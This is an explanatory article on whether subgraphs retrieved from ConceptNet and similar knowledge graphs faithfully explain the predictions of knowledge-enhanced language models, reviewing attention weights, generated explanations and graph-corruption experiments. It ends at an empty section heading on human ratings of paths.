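# Does Grounding Language Models in Knowledge-Graph Subgraphs Make Their Predictions Interpretable?

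## What a retrieved subgraph is and what it might show

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words or score sentences. A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which concepts or entities are nodes and labelled relations are edges. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built many systems that combine the two. For each question, a retrieval program selects a small part of the graph, called the retrieved subgraph, and gives it to the model along with the question. The main purpose is usually to make the answers more accurate, but many developers also say that a person can look at the retrieved facts and learn why the model gave its answer. Whether a person can do so depends on how the system builds the subgraph and what the model does with it.

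### Knowledge graphs and ConceptNet

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, written (head, relation, tail). Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, write "a dog has a tail" as (dog, HasA, tail). The graph they describe, ConceptNet, holds everyday knowledge about words and phrases, and many question-answering systems use it. It began with Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected common-sense statements from the public. Version 5.5 added material from Wiktionary, WordNet and several other sources, including games designed to collect common knowledge, and reached over 21 million edges and over 8 million nodes in many languages. Its designers try to fit all of this material to 36 core relations, which range from specific ones, such as UsedFor and AtLocation, to the loose RelatedTo.

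Question-answering systems use smaller versions. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used one with 799,273 nodes and 2,487,810 edges. *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) merged 42 relation types into 17 to make the graph denser.

A ConceptNet node normally represents a word in all its senses, so "lead" has a single node. Speer and colleagues accepted this ambiguity because such nodes are easy to extract from ordinary text, which is also ambiguous. But the ambiguity causes problems in retrieval. *SALKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the question is "What kind of store does a merchant have if they sell produce?" and the right answer is "market".

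ConceptNet's *en produce* page lists the market as a location of produce, which gives the triple (produce, AtLocation, market). It also lists produce as a type of food, and the *en food* page relates food to market, so a second path connects produce to market through food. But the "produce" node also covers the verb, and its neighbours include "make", "expose" and "music". For the answer, market, ConceptNet lists selling food and buying fresh vegetables as uses. The market node's other neighbours include bear markets, bond markets and Mexico.

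### From question to subgraph

Lin and colleagues describe a three-stage retrieval procedure. *Text-To-KG Alignment* (Wold, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) lists several later question-answering systems, including QA-GNN, that reuse the procedure's matching method without major changes.

The program first matches words in the question and one candidate answer to nodes. It reduces the words to their dictionary forms, drops very common ones and looks for nodes with the same names. In the example, it should find "merchant", "sell", "produce" and "store" in the question and "market" in the answer. Lin and colleagues concede that the matches are imperfect. In a question about what "sort of pain" comes from sitting too close to the television, exact matching returns the irrelevant node "sort" and the ambiguous node "close". The word "kind" in the merchant question could cause the same mistake.

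Next the program collects paths, usually two or three steps long, between the question's nodes and the answer's nodes. From "produce" it can reach "market" in one step, or in two through "food". From "merchant" it can reach "market" in three steps, through "merchandiser" and "seller". ConceptNet's *en merchandiser* page links "merchandiser" to both "merchant" and "seller", and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *seller* page, which draws on ConceptNet, places a seller at a market. The minimal subgraph connecting all the matched nodes would be smaller and neater, but finding it is an NP-complete problem, and Lin and colleagues judged it impractical at ConceptNet's size.

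The collected paths contain a great deal of clutter. Yasunaga and colleagues counted over 400 nodes on average when they allowed three steps. Hence the last stage, pruning. Lin and colleagues score each triple on a path with a separately trained model of the graph, multiply the scores and discard paths that fall below a threshold. Yasunaga and colleagues use a language model instead. They append the name of a node $v$ to the question and the candidate answer, and take as the node's relevance the probability that the language model gives to its name in that context:

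$$\text{relevance}(v) = P_{\text{LM}}(\text{name of } v \mid \text{question, candidate answer}).$$

Their experiments used a limit of two steps and kept the 200 highest-scoring nodes. For the merchant question, this would ideally keep "vegetable" and drop "bond market".

The program starts from a candidate answer as well as from the question, and it repeats the search for every candidate, so wrong answers receive subgraphs too. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the question asks where soldiers who are not deployed eat their food. For the wrong candidate "neighbor's house", the program returned paths from "soldier", "eat" and "food" to "house". The existence of a path from "produce" to "market" is therefore weak evidence of anything, because the program looks for such a path whatever the candidate. Pruning then keeps the nodes and paths that score well for relevance or reliability, so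 what remains will tend to look sensible to a person before the answering model has computed anything.

### Two ways of supplying the subgraph

A knowledge-enhanced classifier scores each candidate answer from the text and the subgraph together: score = f(text, graph). Chan and colleagues break the function into parts. A text encoder turns the question and candidate $x$ into a vector $\mathbf{x}$. A graph encoder turns the subgraph $G$ into a vector $\mathbf{g}$. It is often a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly updates its own vector from those of its neighbours. A small network then scores the two vectors, joined end to end:

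$$\mathbf{x} = f_{\text{text}}(x), \qquad \mathbf{g} = f_{\text{graph}}(G, \mathbf{x}), \qquad \text{score} = f_{\text{task}}(\mathbf{x} \oplus \mathbf{g}).$$

For the merchant question, the classifier scores "market" and each competing answer separately, using a different subgraph for each, and outputs the highest-scoring answer.

The formula does not fix how much the graph contributes. After training, $f_{\text{task}}$ might give $\mathbf{g}$ almost no weight, and the system would still have a subgraph to display. The text also enters twice, because the graph encoder takes $\mathbf{x}$ as an input. KagNet computes its final score from the graph vector alone, but part of that vector comes from the text encoder's output. A display may also include parts of the subgraph that the graph encoder leaves out. In the path-based models that Chan and colleagues tested, the encoder does not use the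 middle node of a two-step path. A display might show a path from "produce" through "food" to "market", although "food" played no part in the calculation.

Large language models usually receive the subgraph in another way, through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches material relevant to a question and adds it to the model's prompt. In GraphRAG, that material is a retrieved subgraph. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes three steps: an AI model builds a graph from a collection of documents, a retriever picks out relevant nodes, edges or paths, and a large language model combines them with the question to write a response. Developers can skip the first step if a graph already exists, and *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs with Graph Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term GraphRAG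 whether the graph is built from documents or already exists.

KAPING, the method in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023), is a simple example. It finds the triples most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. According to *Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer* (2023), KAPING turns a triple into text by joining its subject, relation and object. A prompt for the merchant question might begin with "produce AtLocation market" and "produce IsA food". Next would come the statement that a merchant sells goods, taken from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *merchant* page, and then the question.

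Here one network processes the triples and question together as text, with no separate graph vector, and everything it learned in training about merchants and markets remains in its weights. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, lists some systems that mix the two approaches by using a graph encoder to produce input tokens for the language model. A retriever like KAPING's also uses only the question, without candidate answers to guide its search, so finding "market" among its triples is a little more informative than finding a path to "market" in a multiple-choice system.

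### The claim and the rival account

Wold and colleagues, who studied the quality of retrieved subgraphs, report that people commonly consider knowledge-enhanced systems more interpretable because their reliance on structured information "can be reverse-engineered in order to explain predictions". Lin and colleagues, who built KagNet, call it transparent and interpretable because of its attention scores, the weights it assigns to different paths. Yasunaga and colleagues, who built QA-GNN, suggest that the subgraphs they extract from it amount to "a general method for explaining model predictions".

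The view has carried over to large language models. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* includes a category of systems in which knowledge-graph paths "constrain and justify" the model's reasoning, and *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026), another survey, treats explicit relational structure as a requirement for reliable and interpretable reasoning. The view has some merit, since anyone can read a triple but nobody can tell from a language model's weights why it prefers "market" to another answer.

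The opposing idea is that the subgraph only correlates with the model's reasoning. The question determines which facts the retrieval program selects, and it also determines much of the answer, through the text encoder or the language model's own knowledge. Relevant facts and right answers will therefore tend to occur together even in a system that doesn't use the facts.

On a test split of CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of common-sense questions with five options each, Lin and colleagues measured 55.84% accuracy for the text encoder BERT-Large alone and 57.16% with KagNet added. Yasunaga and colleagues report a larger gain, 4.7% over a text-only baseline. Gains of this size would fit either a model that answers most questions from the text and uses the graph for a few, or one that always uses the graph even though the text would have been enough for most questions.

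### Plausible and faithful explanations

The dispute depends on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took from earlier work and sharpened in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg think explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the most dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

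Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. If people could tell how the model reached its output, they would not need the explanation. Someone who finds (produce, AtLocation, market) a good reason for "market" is applying their own knowledge of shops, not knowledge of the classifier. An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make good decisions, although the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning.

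They also warn against assuming that a model is interpretable because of its design. That claim needs the same tests as any other explanation, and the warning applies to systems that people call transparent because they include a graph. But they consider an all-or-nothing standard unproductive, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and inputs. By that standard, a retrieved subgraph could be a fair explanation of one system's answers but a poor one of another's.

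### Four readings of a subgraph

The statement that a subgraph explains an answer is ambiguous. The table separates four readings of it, using the triple (produce, AtLocation, market).

| Reading | What the triple would show | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The system had this fact when it produced "market" | A record of the model's input |
| Support | This fact is a good reason to answer "market" | Human judgement or a logical derivation |
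| Influence | Without this fact, the output or its score would have been different | A rerun with the fact removed or altered |
| Use | The model combined this fact with the question in a particular way | Analysis of the computation inside the model |

Availability is the easiest to establish, and it is useful because an auditor who finds a false triple in the input can correct the graph. Support is close to plausibility. Faithfulness requires at least influence, and a full account of the model's reasoning also requires use. Reverse-engineering a prediction would seem to require such an account.

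A fact can support an answer without influencing it. If the text encoder already scores "market" well above the other options, removing the triple could leave the choice unchanged. A path can also influence an answer without giving a reason for it. Lin and colleagues remark that shorter and denser connections between question and answer could in themselves make an answer more plausible. If a graph encoder learned little besides that pattern, a path through the verb "produce" would raise the score of "market" as much as a path through vegetables. Chan and colleagues also caution that the paths a model weights as useful may not be the ones a person would judge useful.

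A fact's influence on the score also doesn't establish that the model uses what the fact says. If the score falls when (produce, AtLocation, market) is removed, the model may have drawn on the meaning of AtLocation, or the score may have fallen because the graph has one fewer connection. A fact can also matter even if removing it alone has no effect. Without the direct link, "produce" is still connected to "market" through "food", so the score may not change. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests which erase the supposedly important parts of an input assume that the parts contribute independently, and they decline to endorse that assumption. It is especially doubtful in a graph, where several paths often join the same two nodes.

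## Attention weights and highlighted paths as explanations

A retrieved subgraph can hold hundreds of nodes, too many for a person to take in as an explanation. Developers therefore usually display only the part that received the most attention. Attention is a way of combining several vectors into one. The model computes a raw score $a_i$ for each vector, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the vectors in proportion to their weights. The usual conversion is the softmax function:

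$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

In a knowledge-enhanced classifier, the vectors may stand for paths through the subgraph or for the neighbours of a node.

### Attention in KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN

KagNet computes attention at two levels. Lin and colleagues pair each concept in the question with each concept in the candidate answer, such as "produce" with "market", and encode every path between the two as a vector. Let $\mathbf{p}_{ijk}$ be the vector for path $k$ between question concept $i$ and answer concept $j$. The raw scores for paths and for pairs are

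$$a_{ijk} = \mathbf{T}_{ij}\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{p}_{ijk}, \qquad b_{ij} = \mathbf{s}\,\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{T}_{ij}.$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the text encoder's vector for the question and candidate, $\mathbf{T}_{ij}$ is a vector computed from $\mathbf{s}$ and the two concepts, and the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ hold learned weights. One softmax runs over the paths within each pair and another over the pairs. To interpret a prediction, Lin and colleagues select the pairs with the highest weights and the top one or two paths for each. They illustrate the method with a single question. They judge the selected paths highly relevant and note that the stray concept "fountain" received little weight.

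KagNet's formula for weighting concept pairs does not include the path vectors, so a pair can rank first because of the text and its two concepts, regardless of what the paths between them contain. For the few pairs with no path, KagNet uses a random vector in place of the path information, and even such a pair could receive a high weight.

*Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced MHGRN, a graph neural network in which messages travel along whole paths instead of one edge at a time. A path's raw score is a sum of terms for the types of its two end nodes (question, answer or other), each relation on the path, and each pair of consecutive relations. The pair terms are meant to lower the scores of illogical sequences, such as AtLocation followed by CapableOf. The raw scores are normalized into attention weights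 that sum to one over all paths of the same length that arrive at the same node.

To explain an answer, MHGRN picks the answer node with the highest weight, then the highest-weighted path length at that node, then the top path of that length. Feng and colleagues present this path as evidence for the prediction and show two examples, both from questions the model answered correctly.

In MHGRN, a path's raw score depends on the concepts along it only through the types of the two end nodes. If ConceptNet placed both "produce" and "merchant" at a market, the two AtLocation edges would get equal weight. The attention can give one kind of path more weight than another, but a reader of the display will probably think it gave more weight to a particular fact.

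QA-GNN adds the text of the question and candidate answer to the graph as a node, called the context node, and connects it to the concepts the text mentions. In each of five layers, every node divides its attention among itself and its neighbours. The raw score for two nodes depends on their current vectors, types and relevance scores, and on the relation between them. Yasunaga and colleagues then search outwards from the context node along the edges with high weights. In one example, the search reaches "elevator" and "basement", then "building", then the predicted answer, "office building". In another, "sea" and "ocean" connect "crab" to "salt water". Yasunaga and colleagues consider these displays more general than those of KagNet and MHGRN, because the highlighted part can branch instead of forming a single path.

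### QA-GNN and negated questions

Yasunaga and colleagues also edited questions to see whether the attention changed sensibly. One original question was what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair, and the options included "hair brush" and "art supply". In QA-GNN's first layer, the context node spread its attention over "hair" and "round brush". By the last layer, the weight was high on "round brush" and low on "hair", and the model correctly answered "art supply". When they deleted "not", the weight on "hair" was high and the answer changed to "hair brush". When they instead replaced "hair" with "art" and kept the negation, the weight on "art" was low and the answer was again "hair brush". RoBERTa, the text-only model, answered "hair brush" all three times.

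They also measured accuracy on the CommonsenseQA test questions that contain words such as "no", "not" or "unlikely":

| Model | All questions (%) | Questions with negation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, text only | 68.7 | 54.2 |
| KagNet | 69.0 | 54.2 |
| MHGRN | 71.1 | 54.8 |
| QA-GNN | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| QA-GNN without edges between context node and graph | 71.5 | 55.1 |

KagNet gains nothing on negated questions, which fits Lin and colleagues' remark that its retrieval stage ignores negation words. QA-GNN gains 4.6 points over RoBERTa on these questions, about the same as its gain on all questions, so it is not especially good at negation. The older systems lose most of their advantage on negated questions. Cutting the edges to the context node lowers QA-GNN's score by 3.7 points on negated questions and 1.9 points overall, which is good evidence that connecting the text to the graph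 helps with negation on average.

The shifts in attention are weaker evidence. ConceptNet's triples about brushes and hair are the same with or without "not", so the information about negation has to come from the text. The text encoder's vector initializes the context node and also feeds directly into the final score. Deleting "not" changes that vector, so the attention and the answer could change together without the attention causing the answer. A better test would keep the question the same, raise the weight on "hair" again and see whether the answer changes, but Yasunaga and colleagues report no such experiment.

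The examples also include a failure. QA-GNN correctly predicts that someone who has to read a very dry book may become "bored", and it switches to "interested" when the question contains one negation. But it still answers "interested" when there are two negations and the question is what a reader may *not* become if the book is *not* dry, where the correct answer is "bored". It may have learned that one negation reverses the answer without learning that a second reverses it back.

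### How an irrelevant path can receive 90% of the attention

Attention weights in the graph encoder sum to one whether the graph determines the answer or contributes almost nothing to it. In both MHGRN and QA-GNN, the text vector feeds directly into the final score, so the graph's share of the score can be tiny.

Suppose that a simplified classifier adds a text score $t$ to a small multiple of a graph score $g$:

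$$\text{score} = t + 0.02\,g.$$

Suppose the candidate "market" in the merchant question has two paths. The direct path from "produce" has a raw attention score of 2.2, and the path through "food" has a score of 0. Since $e^{2.2} \approx 9.03$ and $e^{0} = 1$, the direct path gets a weight of $9.03/10.03 \approx 0.90$ and the other gets 0.10. If the direct path has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0.5, the graph score is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$. Suppose also that the only competing answer is "office", with a graph score of 0.5.

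| | "market" | "office" |
|---|---|---|
| Text score | 4.000 | 1.000 |
| Graph score × 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Total | 4.019 | 1.010 |

The total score for "market" is higher by 3.009, and the graph contributes 0.009 of that margin. This gives "market" a probability of 95.30%, compared with 95.26% without the graph. A display of the attention weights would still show (produce, AtLocation, market) with 90% of the attention, and most people would think it an excellent reason for the answer.

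The softmax weights also don't show when every path is useless, because they depend only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of −10 and −12.2 produce the same weights as 2.2 and 0. If there is just one path, it gets a weight of 1 whatever its score. The top path for the wrong answer, "office", might also have a weight of 0.9.

The problem also affects KagNet, whose graph vector includes information from the text through $\mathbf{T}_{ij}$. When Lin and colleagues gave KagNet text vectors from RoBERTa, its accuracy on the official development set rose only from 77.47% to 77.56%, a net gain of one question out of 1,221. The graph may have improved some answers and worsened others, but KagNet would have ranked paths for every question either way.

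### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already debated whether attention explains the predictions of text classifiers, where the weights fall on words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much a small change in each input would change the output. They also found that very different weights could give equivalent predictions, both when they shuffled a trained model's attention weights and when they searched, for each text, for the weights most unlike the originals that left the prediction nearly the same. They argued that the original weights do not faithfully explain a prediction if other weights would also have produced it.

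Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlation but objected to the substitution of weights. The component that computes a model's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had overwritten its output separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the substitute weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter were also not surprised that substitutes exist. The film reviews in one dataset average 179 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the classifier reduces each review to a single number, which many different weightings could yield. They considered attention one possible explanation of a prediction, so finding another would not refute it.

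Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests of their own, including one that gives every word equal attention weight and retrains the model. On hospital discharge summaries, the F1 score for detecting diabetes (a measure that counts both false alarms and missed cases) fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On a set of news articles, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They saw no point in using attention to explain predictions when the model performs almost as well without learned attention weights.

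Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. For film reviews, one such model scored 0.905, slightly above the original's 0.902, although its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.693. So Jain and Wallace were right that alternatives exist. But the original weights were more useful to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. This network scored 0.905 on the film reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful one, and that their results should caution anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account.

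Later work moved towards other measures. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words to see how soon the decision flipped, and found that attention combined with its gradient ranked the words better than attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who questioned why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure an input's importance already exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes the view that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

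### What follows for graph attention

Removing path attention from the graph systems is roughly comparable to the test with equal weights. KagNet's test accuracy with BERT-Large fell by 1.1 points without attention over paths, which removed most of its advantage over the text encoder alone. MHGRN's accuracy on development questions fell from 74.45% to 73.26% without its path attention. These models benefit from attention, so their weights are not arbitrary. But an average benefit of about one point doesn't show whether the top path influenced any particular answer.

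Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, note that graph researchers have had no comparably thorough debate, and that most simply average an edge's attention over the layers. They show why the average misleads. In a two-layer network, a message that crosses an edge in the first layer has to pass through the second layer before it reaches the node that the network is classifying. In their example, an edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, which averages 0.575. But the first-layer message is then multiplied by another weight of 0.25 on its way to the output. Their method, GATT, multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the routes:

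$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475.$$

Shin and colleagues report that this correction makes attention considerably more faithful, and conclude that attention-based graph networks are highly explainable if the weights are processed properly. This is the strongest evidence for graph attention so far, and it should matter for QA-GNN, which passes messages through five layers. But in their experiments the graph network makes the whole prediction. GATT redistributes credit among edges, so it would not reveal that a separate text encoder had determined the answer. The merchant example has only one layer of attention, so the correction would leave the 0.9 unchanged.

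### From ranked nodes to written explanations

Two related systems use a large language model to turn graph attention into prose. *LMExplainer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) retrieves and prunes a subgraph of ConceptNet much as QA-GNN does, and processes it with a similar five-layer graph attention network. It ranks the nodes by attention and selects the top ones as "reason-elements". It then gives GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 the question, the predicted answer and these elements, and prompts it to explain why each element supports the prediction and then why the other options are less likely.

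*XplainLLM* (Chen, Chen et al., 2023) applied the same design to RoBERTa-large and Llama-3-8B and published 24,204 of the resulting explanations as a dataset.

The LMExplainer paper describes the graph as a "surrogate" for the language model. In explainability research, a surrogate is normally a separate, simpler model that imitates the one under study. LMExplainer's graph network is instead part of the predictor. The probability of an answer depends on the language model's vector $\mathbf{H}$, the graph network's final node vectors $\mathbf{h}$ and its attention weights $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$:

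$$P(a \mid q) \propto \exp\big(\text{MLP}(\mathbf{H}, \mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\alpha})\big),$$

where MLP is a small neural network. Training rewards the whole system for correct answers, not for agreement with the original language model.

The language model alone and the combined system answer some questions differently. On the CommonsenseQA test split, RoBERTa-large alone scored 70.19% and the combined system 77.31%, so they must disagree on at least 7% of the questions. With Llama-2-7B, adding the graph lowered test accuracy from 78.24% to 77.36%. The explanations therefore apply to the combined system and cannot show how the language model would have answered alone. They may not show why the combined system answered as it did either, because the text vector enters the final score directly.

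XplainLLM also offers a way to explain closed models such as GPT-4. It retrieves explanations for similar questions from the dataset and puts them in the model's prompt as examples to follow when it writes its own explanation. These examples explain what RoBERTa or Llama-3 did. The graph network is not part of the closed model and has not been fitted to its behaviour.

The ranked nodes are sometimes odd. For a question about what might happen if someone sets a cup on a table carelessly, LMExplainer's top five were "cold day", "careless", "past can", "quite possible" and "written document". The language model wrote that the person was careless and had quite possibly spilled things in the past, which made "spillage" likely. It did not mention the cold day or the document. In an example from XplainLLM, Lucy is upset that John cannot express affection, and the answer is "unfeeling". The top five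 include "delay" and "abiogenesis", the origin of life from non-living matter. According to the explanation, the elements seem unrelated at first but could connect to "emotional disconnect".

These nodes may really have had the highest attention. If so, the list alone is more informative than the prose, because a reader could see from it that the attention has little to do with sensible reasons. A language model that has the answer and instructions to justify it can write a good paragraph about almost any five words.

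### What the human evaluations measured

In the LMExplainer evaluation, Chen and colleagues showed explanations for 20 randomly chosen questions to experts in language processing and to 50 members of the public. The raters marked seven statements as "disagree", "neutral" or "agree". The statements included "This is a good explanation" and one saying that the explanation of how the AI model works is accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts gave 0.91 for overall quality and 0.93 for accuracy, and the public gave 0.85 for both. The XplainLLM paper contains the same table of ratings.

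The raters had the question, the options, the prediction and the explanation, so they could not check whether the model had used the reason-elements. XplainLLM defines the accuracy rating as agreement with the evaluator's knowledge or expectations, which makes it a measure of plausibility. The ratings also depended on whether the model was right, even though an explanation can accurately describe how the model made a mistake. The public's accuracy rating fell from 0.87 for correct predictions to 0.64 for wrong ones, and its understandability rating fell from 0.91 to 0.74.

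The automatic scores have a similar weakness. GPT-4 rates each explanation's faithfulness from 1 to 5 while acting as a "perfect" version of the model, but it reads only text and cannot inspect the model's computation. In the LMExplainer tests, its scores for faithfulness and accuracy separated correct predictions from incorrect ones every time. A measure of faithfulness should not depend on whether the answer is right, though such scores would be useful for spotting errors.

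A more direct test would ask people to predict the model's answers. One group would see questions with highlighted subgraphs, another would see the questions alone, and both would then guess the model's answers to new or edited questions. The original questions wouldn't work because a highlighted path that ends at "market" reveals the answer. The papers on KagNet, MHGRN, QA-GNN, LMExplainer and XplainLLM report no such study. Other researchers have had people rate MHGRN's paths, but rating a path is a different task from predicting an answer. QA-GNN's double negation example would make a good test item. Someone who had seen the attention move away from "hair" would probably expect the model to handle "not" correctly, and would wrongly predict the answer "bored".

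## What happens to predictions when the graph is corrupted

If a classifier bases its answers on the facts in its graph, false facts should make the answers worse. Raman, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2021). They trained each classifier with the real graph, froze its weights, altered every edge of the graph and then gave the classifier the test questions. Accuracy on one benchmark barely changed even after they deleted almost the whole graph, but on another, simple alterations eliminated all the accuracy the graph had added.

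### Five ways to alter a graph

The question-answering experiments covered two classifiers, MHGRN and RN. MHGRN's attention depends mainly on the relations along a path. RN is a relation network that encodes the paths between question and answer concepts and combines them with attention. Both used BERT-Base as their text encoder and ConceptNet as their graph.

Four of the alterations pick edges at random:

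- **Relation swapping** exchanges the relations of two edges. If (produce, AtLocation, market) trades relations with (produce, IsA, food), the graph will place produce at food and describe it as a type of market.
- **Relation replacement** gives an edge the relation that a scoring model considers least likely for its two nodes. The result might be (produce, Desires, market).
- **Edge rewiring** keeps the head and the relation but substitutes a tail that is not a neighbour of the head, as in (produce, AtLocation, piano).
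- **Edge deletion** removes the edge. In the full version of this test, Raman and colleagues deleted all but ten edges.

The fifth method, RL-RR, also replaces relations, but it chooses the replacements by reinforcement learning. A program changes one edge at a time and learns by trial and error which changes earn the most reward. The reward is higher when the frozen classifier is more accurate and when the altered graph differs more in meaning from the original. The program is therefore searching for a graph that is full of false statements but still lets the classifier predict accurately.

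An alteration that hardly changes the graph would be a poor test, so Raman and colleagues also measured how far each altered graph had moved from the original. Their measure of meaning, the aggregated triple score (ATS), relies on a model trained to estimate how likely a triple is to belong to the original graph $G$. If $s_G$ is that estimate and $T'$ is the set of triples in the altered graph $G'$, then

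$$\text{ATS}(G, G') = \frac{1}{|T'|}\sum_{(h,r,t)\in T'} s_G(h,r,t).$$

The scoring model is imperfect, so ConceptNet scores 0.940 against itself instead of 1. Two other measures compare structure, one by how often a node's neighbours connect to each other and the other by how many edges each node has. Raman and colleagues compute both separately for each relation, so swapping labels lowers them even though every connection stays in place.

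In the CommonsenseQA experiments, the ATS fell to 0.505 after rewiring and to about 0.32 after either kind of relation replacement. It stayed at 0.933 after deletion because it averages only the triples that remain, and ten true triples score well. The measure based on neighbours did fall after deletion, from 1 to 0.126.

### Accuracy on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. OpenBookQA is a benchmark of elementary science questions with four options each. The last three rows give the accuracy when vectors inside the classifier are replaced with zeros or random numbers.

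| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Original | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Edges rewired | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| Edges deleted | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
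| Relations replaced by RL-RR | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |
| Zero vector for subgraph | 53.10 | 53.99 | 64.80 | 66.40 |
| Random vector for subgraph | 52.60 | 52.48 | 64.75 | 65.90 |
| Random vectors for nodes and relations | 53.02 | 54.03 | 64.45 | 64.85 |

On OpenBookQA, the original graph raises RN's score from 62.0% to 66.8%, and RN still scores 66.8% when all but ten edges are deleted. None of the five alterations lowers either classifier's score by more than one point. Ten edges from a graph as large as ConceptNet can supply a reason for hardly any of the questions. The gain over the text-only model therefore can't come from the facts that a display of retrieved paths would show.

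CommonsenseQA gives nearly the opposite result, and the classifiers do seem to respond to what is in the graph. The graph adds 3.5 points to RN and 3.8 to MHGRN, and all four simple alterations bring accuracy back to the text-only level or below it. The decline is gradual, with MHGRN losing its advantage once relation replacement has changed about 60% of the edges, or once swapping has changed all of them. Only RL-RR preserves much of the benefit, about 52% for RN and 56% for MHGRN, although its graph has about the same ATS as simple relation replacement produces.

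How CommonsenseQA was built probably explains part of the difference. Each question is based on concepts and relations from ConceptNet, so the uncorrupted graph often contains the fact behind the question. A classifier can learn to use such facts during training, and corrupting the graph removes them. OpenBookQA questions don't come from ConceptNet, and neither do most practical questions, so OpenBookQA is the more realistic test.

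Small differences between rows are weak evidence. The value 53.42 appears four times in the CommonsenseQA columns and 52.22 appears twice, which is surprising for averages over three runs with different alterations.

### Replacing the subgraph with noise

Raman and colleagues included the zero and random vectors to check whether the altered graphs still carried usable information. With any of these replacements, the classifiers score close to the text-only result on CommonsenseQA. RL-RR does clearly better than noise, so its altered graph must still contain useful information.

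On OpenBookQA, the classifiers do worse with noise than with any altered graph, but they still beat the text-only model. With a zero vector in place of the subgraph, RN scores 64.8%, keeping 2.8 of the 4.8 points that the graph appeared to add. MHGRN keeps 4.4 of its 6 points. A zero vector contains no facts, so more than half of the apparent benefit must come from something else. Training with a graph may have improved the rest of the classifier, or separately trained networks may differ by a few points.

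The remaining gap of about two points between the zero vector and the deleted graph is harder to explain, since deletion leaves almost no edges. But it does leave the nodes, so the classifier may still receive vectors for concepts such as "produce" and "market", which could help even with no fact connecting them. If so, the words that the retrieval program matched would matter more than the paths it found.

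### Recommender systems

Raman and colleagues repeated the experiment with two recommender systems, KGCN and RippleNet, which use a graph of facts about films or musicians to predict what a user will like. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a system ranks an item the user likes above one the user doesn't, so random guessing scores 50%. They also withheld most of the training data, because a graph should help most when there is little data about users.

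Simple swaps or replacements of all the relations lowered AUC by at most 0.12 points in any test, and RL-RR lowered it by at most 0.21. Changing the connections had a larger effect. On the music dataset Last.FM, RippleNet's AUC fell from 56.23% to 53.74% after rewiring, and to 51.04% when each node received random neighbours. KGCN, however, scored 55.91% with random neighbours and 55.99% with the real graph, so it seems to benefit from having neighbours regardless of which ones they are. Both systems work almost as well with the wrong relations on the edges, so a path such as "same director" would be a poor explanation of their recommendations.

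### How people rated the paths

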